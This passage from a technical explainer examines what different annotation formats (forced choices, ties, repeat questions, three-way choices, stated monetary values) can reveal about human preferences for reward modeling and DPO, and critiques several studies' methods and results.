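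- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average lean. The share of forced choices that go to the first response is (1 + μ)/2.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans across annotators. It is zero if everyone leans the same way to the same degree.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the average chance that an annotator has no strict preference. It covers ties, refusals, indecision and responses that the annotator can't compare.

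Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. Even with unlimited data, every combination of τ and α that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the votes equally well. When the vote is evenly split, μ is 0, so τ and α can take any values that add up to at most 1. Only a unanimous vote rules out both persistent disagreement and missing preferences.

Different populations can also produce the same lopsided vote. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of annotators choose the clear explanation A over the vague B because everyone has the same reward gap of 1 and makes random errors. The vote would be the same if 73% always chose A and 27% always chose B, or if 46% always chose A and the other 54% had no preference and guessed. Nobody in the last population prefers B, but a reward model learns a gap of 1 in all three cases.

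### Repeat questions and a tie option

Researchers can detect persistent disagreement by asking the same person twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is twice the difference between the rate at which two annotators disagree and the rate at which one annotator gives two different answers. If annotators can also declare a tie or abstain, the share who do so gives α directly.

| Population | μ, τ, α | Forced choices | One person gives two different answers | Uses a tie option |
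|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0, 0, 0 | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two lasting camps | 0, 1, 0 | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 0, 0, 1 | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

A developer needs to both repeat questions to the same people and offer a tie option to measure random answers, missing preferences, and lasting disagreement between groups separately. Repeated questions alone can't distinguish random answers from missing preferences, and a tie option alone can't distinguish random answers from lasting disagreement.

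τ can be positive when the only lasting difference is between people who prefer A and people who don't care, so a positive τ doesn't prove that there are opposing camps. In the population where 46% always choose A and 54% guess, two different annotators disagree 39% of the time and one annotator asked twice gives different answers 27% of the time, so τ is about 0.25.

The theorem assumes that people without a preference pick each response half the time. If they tend to pick the longer response, even μ becomes uncertain. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and pick the longer response 70% of the time, while the other 60% split evenly. The longer response then gets 58% of the votes, although the annotators with a preference favour neither response overall. The repeat method also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which is false if annotators remember what they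 chose.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied these assumptions. They simulated pairs that called for averaging, personalization or a further question, and gave all three groups the same pattern of votes. With forced choices alone, a rule for picking the right action did little better than chance. Adding either repeats or abstentions resolved part of the confusion, and adding both resolved nearly all of it.

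For the values in that simulation, the proven 95% guarantee on a single pair requires about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated questions and 570 answers with an abstain option. The simulation itself needed only 512 forced choices and at most 64 of each of the others, but most preference datasets have only one to five labels per pair. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting repeats on a small subset of the data.

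Small human studies suggest that both problems are real. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" labels to test their models. The 68.0% is not enough to calculate τ, which also depends on how often different people disagree about the same pairs.

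In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. They gave the same answer in 44.0% of comparisons and chose opposite winners in only 10.0%. In the remaining 46%, one chose a winner and the other declared a tie. If ties had not been allowed and the person who declared one had guessed a winner instead, they would have disagreed in about half of those cases, raising the rate of apparent conflict from 10% to at least 33%.

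### Why annotators disagree

A high τ shows that disagreement lasts, but not what causes it. Saravanan and colleagues caution that people may disagree because they hold different values, or only because they read the task differently or use different grading rules.

For *Diverging Preferences*, researchers read pairs on which annotators had clearly disagreed to find out why. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each of two datasets, and then three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. The table leaves out two rare causes.

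| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A minority of the disagreements came from errors that annotators could have missed or weighed differently, which is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. But the researchers inferred the causes themselves instead of asking the annotators, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6). They also excluded pairs that received only ties and slight preferences, where random answers should be most common, so the percentages don't describe disagreement in general.

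Few of these causes of disagreement are deep differences in values. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Two annotators could want the same thing from an assistant and still disagree about what this user meant. A preference for short answers is a lasting taste, but it is weak evidence about a person's ethics. Disagreements over whether to refuse a request are closer to what most people mean by values.

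Ordinary reward models give little sign that people disagree about a pair. For one model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings averaged across annotators, the average reward gap was 1.57 on pairs where people agreed about the winner, 1.34 on pairs where they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 on pairs they agreed were tied. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge named a winner about as often for divided pairs (73.8%) as for pairs with an agreed winner (73.1%).

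The researchers also trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so that a divisive response can have a middling mean and a high variance. They trained it on every annotator's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. The table shows how well each model distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on in MultiPref. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

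| Reward model | Detecting divided pairs | Predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 64.8% |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.549 | 53.3% |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.615 | 66.4% |

The graded version did best at both tasks, but it also used a different loss and allowed for correlation between the two responses' rewards, so the graded labels may not explain all of its advantage. A score of 0.615 is also closer to guessing than to perfect detection.

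### Finding groups with three responses

A variance shows that people disagree about a response, but not whether those who agree on it also agree on other responses. A developer who wants to serve different groups needs to know what each group prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that anonymous choices between two responses can't reveal this, even with one answer from each of infinitely many people, but choices among three responses can.

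In one model, a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as detail, warmth and formality. The weights differ from person to person, and the developer wants to know how they are distributed. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits 50–50. One half chooses the first response with probability σ(d) and the other with probability σ(−d), which average to 0.5, where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference in reward between the two responses for the first half. The developer therefore can't tell from the votes whether the two halves disagree about detail, disagree about warmth, or are all indifferent to every feature.

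Unequal camps also partly cancel out. If 70% of people want more detail and 30% want less just as strongly, the minority cancels out 30 points of the majority. In pairwise data, this population looks the same as one in which 40% want more detail and 60% don't care.

A third response breaks the symmetry. Suppose three explanations are equally good except in their level of detail, which is 1, 0 or −1. One camp's reward is 2 times the level of detail, and the other camp's is −2 times it. If each person picks a favourite according to the Plackett-Luce model, the results are:

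| Population | Any two of the three | Most detailed | Middle | Least detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, weights of 2 and −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Two camps, weights of 1 and −1 | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Nobody cares about detail | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When people are split into camps that prefer opposite extremes, offering a middle response reveals the split, because few people pick it as their favourite. The stronger the camps' preferences, the fewer people pick it.

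Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a theorem in economics that Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It requires at least three options per choice and the following assumptions:

- Each person's choices follow the Plackett-Luce formula, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.
- The features vary enough, in every direction, to separate the effect of one from another.
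- The prompts and responses a person sees do not depend on that person's preferences.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.

The assumption about prompts fails on a site such as Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts. The assumption about choices matters just as much, because the method would misjudge how strong the camps are if people avoid the middle option out of habit or pick it as a safe compromise.

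Collecting three-way choices helps only if the model trained on them allows for more than one group of people. If a developer splits each ranking into pairs and trains on them separately, this loses the extra information, and every pair in the example is 50–50 again. Fitting a single reward to people's first choices is worse, because it would score the middle response about 1.3 points below both extremes, even though both camps rank it second.

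Chidambaram and colleagues do this by alternating between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each group and training a separate DPO model for each group, with annotators weighted by those probabilities. They tested the method on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made only one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table gives the share of test pairs that the best of the trained models ordered correctly for each personality.

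| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups inferred from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Groups inferred from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known groups and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theorem predicts, three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, but only by 3 to 7 points. Accuracy remained far below what the researchers achieved when they knew each annotator's group. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain might have appeared even without opposite groups.

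Pairs can reveal an individual's preferences if the developer knows which answers came from the same person and that person answers enough varied questions. The number of questions needed grows with the number of features in the reward, and a realistic reward model could have thousands. In another simulation, each annotator answered 32 survey questions as a typical resident of Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan would. Compared with a single DPO model, inferring groups from these pairs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points for two countries and lowered it by 1 to 2 points for the other two.

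### Trading one prompt against another

Forced choices don't show how strongly a person prefers one response to another, and this matters even when only one person's preferences count. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall.

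According to an impossibility theorem, no training method that uses only the order of responses can always select the best available model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one prompt and the second better on the other. Suppose two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Both would label every pair the same way, so any training method would give them the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them. More labels wouldn't help because the two developers' datasets would stay identical.

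The theorem matters only when a model can't improve on every prompt at once. If some available model gave the best response to every prompt, ranking the responses to each prompt would be enough to find it. Real training seems to involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell.

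Bradley-Terry rewards can't settle a trade-off between two improvements, because they reflect what share of people prefer each one, not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so both improvements would get equally large reward gaps.

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" show that the medical correction is worth more than either improvement in style. That is enough to choose between the correction and one such improvement, but not between the correction and two of them, or twenty. Asking which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues did, has the same limit. To add up gains and losses across prompts, a developer needs numbers whose differences have a consistent meaning.

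### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum use money as that scale. For more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference dataset, they had five people state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair with a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, the worse response to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

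They train on these values with a version of DPO that they call cardinal DPO. Its loss is

loss = (d − w)²,

where d is the implicit reward gap and w is the stated value of the improvement. A value of 5 therefore pulls the gap towards 5. They prove that with enough data, a reward model trained on this kind of loss leads to the best available model, provided that people report their values accurately and each dollar is worth the same to them.

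In the first of three experiments, the candidates were mixtures of two models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the annotator preferred cardinal DPO's choice in 32 of these, preferred DPO's in 4 and liked both models equally in 12. This is the most direct evidence that stated values help with trade-offs. However, the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may exaggerate the advantage.

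The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Cardinal DPO received the exact reward gap for each pair, and DPO received only the winner. Cardinal DPO's responses scored 50% higher on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The labels had no noise and came from the same kind of model that graded the results, so the experiment shows how useful perfect labels of preference strength could be but doesn't test human labels.

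The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human data. The first four rows give the percentage of held-out pairs that the implicit rewards ordered correctly.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
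| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

We would expect this pattern if cardinal DPO concentrates on the differences people value most. But an accuracy of 51% is barely better than guessing, so neither model learned much about the annotators' preferences. The style results are consistent with a sample of as few as nine pairs, and the gain on Arena-Hard amounts to about ten of its 500 prompts. The results also depend heavily on the penalty constant β. At β = 0.01, accuracy on all pairs was 50% for DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO, and at β = 0.25 it was 34% for both.

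None of the experiments separates the effect of the strength labels from the effect of the loss. Cardinal DPO also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which gives every pair a finite target. A fair control would use the squared loss with the same target for every pair, so that only the strength information differed.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the random error in each choice is logistic, but it assumes nothing about how strengths are distributed across different pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their data contradict the model because the stated values aren't logistically distributed, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

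### What a stated price measures

The price someone offers depends on their wealth as well as their preferences. Someone with little money might offer $2 for a correction that a wealthier person would price at $20, even if both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's values by their standard deviation, which removes this difference but also removes real differences in how much people care. If one annotator gives three improvements values of 1, 1 and 4 and another gives them 10, 10 and 40, rescaling makes the two identical, whether the second person is richer or cares more about the improvements.

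The annotators also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and actual payments broadly similar, but that research mostly concerns goods people can buy, and few people have experience pricing a better paragraph. Agreement was only about 67% on a small set of pairs that several annotators labelled.

Their theorem doesn't have to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences because it concerns only the developer's. In practice, five annotators provided the data, and a developer who wants a model to serve the public has to combine many people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the best target for a single model is the average reward across user types, and shows that this average can't be determined from anonymous choices. Ordinary DPO instead ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average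 chance of beating the alternatives.

The average preference can favour one response while most votes go to the other. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 2 and 40% prefer B by a gap of 4. The average gap favours B by 0.4, but A gets about 54% of the votes. People with a gap of 4 choose their preferred response 98% of the time, compared with 88% for a gap of 2, so the stronger preference has little extra effect on the vote. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

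A developer who knows which type of user made each choice can estimate a reward for each type, but can't tell whether a point of reward means the same to every type. The logistic formula sets the scale of the rewards by how consistently people choose, so a group that chooses more consistently appears to care more. Averaging the rewards treats that difference in consistency as a difference in strength of preference. The developer needs a rule from outside the data for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

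Even when the strengths of people's preferences are perfectly comparable, each is a judgment about two responses. A parent who would pay $5 for the clear explanation over the vague one might care about accuracy, brevity or keeping a child interested. Those reasons lead to different choices on the next prompt, where the most accurate answer may be long and dull. The feature weights in Chidambaram and colleagues' model come closer to describing what a person cares about, but the model can only include features that the developer has measured.

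### Which format answers which question

| Question | What to ask annotators | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do more people choose? | A forced choice | People without a preference guess fairly |
| How many people have no preference? | A choice with a tie or abstain option | People use the option when it applies |
| Are the responses equal, or hard to compare? | Separate buttons for each | Annotators can tell the difference |
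| Does the disagreement last? | The same question again, later | The second answer doesn't depend on the first |
| What groups exist, if each person answers once? | A favourite among three, or a ranking | Choices follow the assumed formula |
| What does one person prefer in general? | Many varied pairs, linked to that person | The pairs cover every relevant feature |
| Is one large gain worth several small losses? | A value on a common scale, such as money | The scale means the same on every prompt |
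| Why did someone choose a response? | A written reason or a follow-up question | People know and report their reasons |

A ranking of three options doesn't show whether a person would give the same answers again, and a price doesn't show whether two people who disagree belong to different groups. Most of the datasets in the earlier experiments record preference strength or rank but not repeated answers from the same people, so they can't show how much of the disagreement would last.
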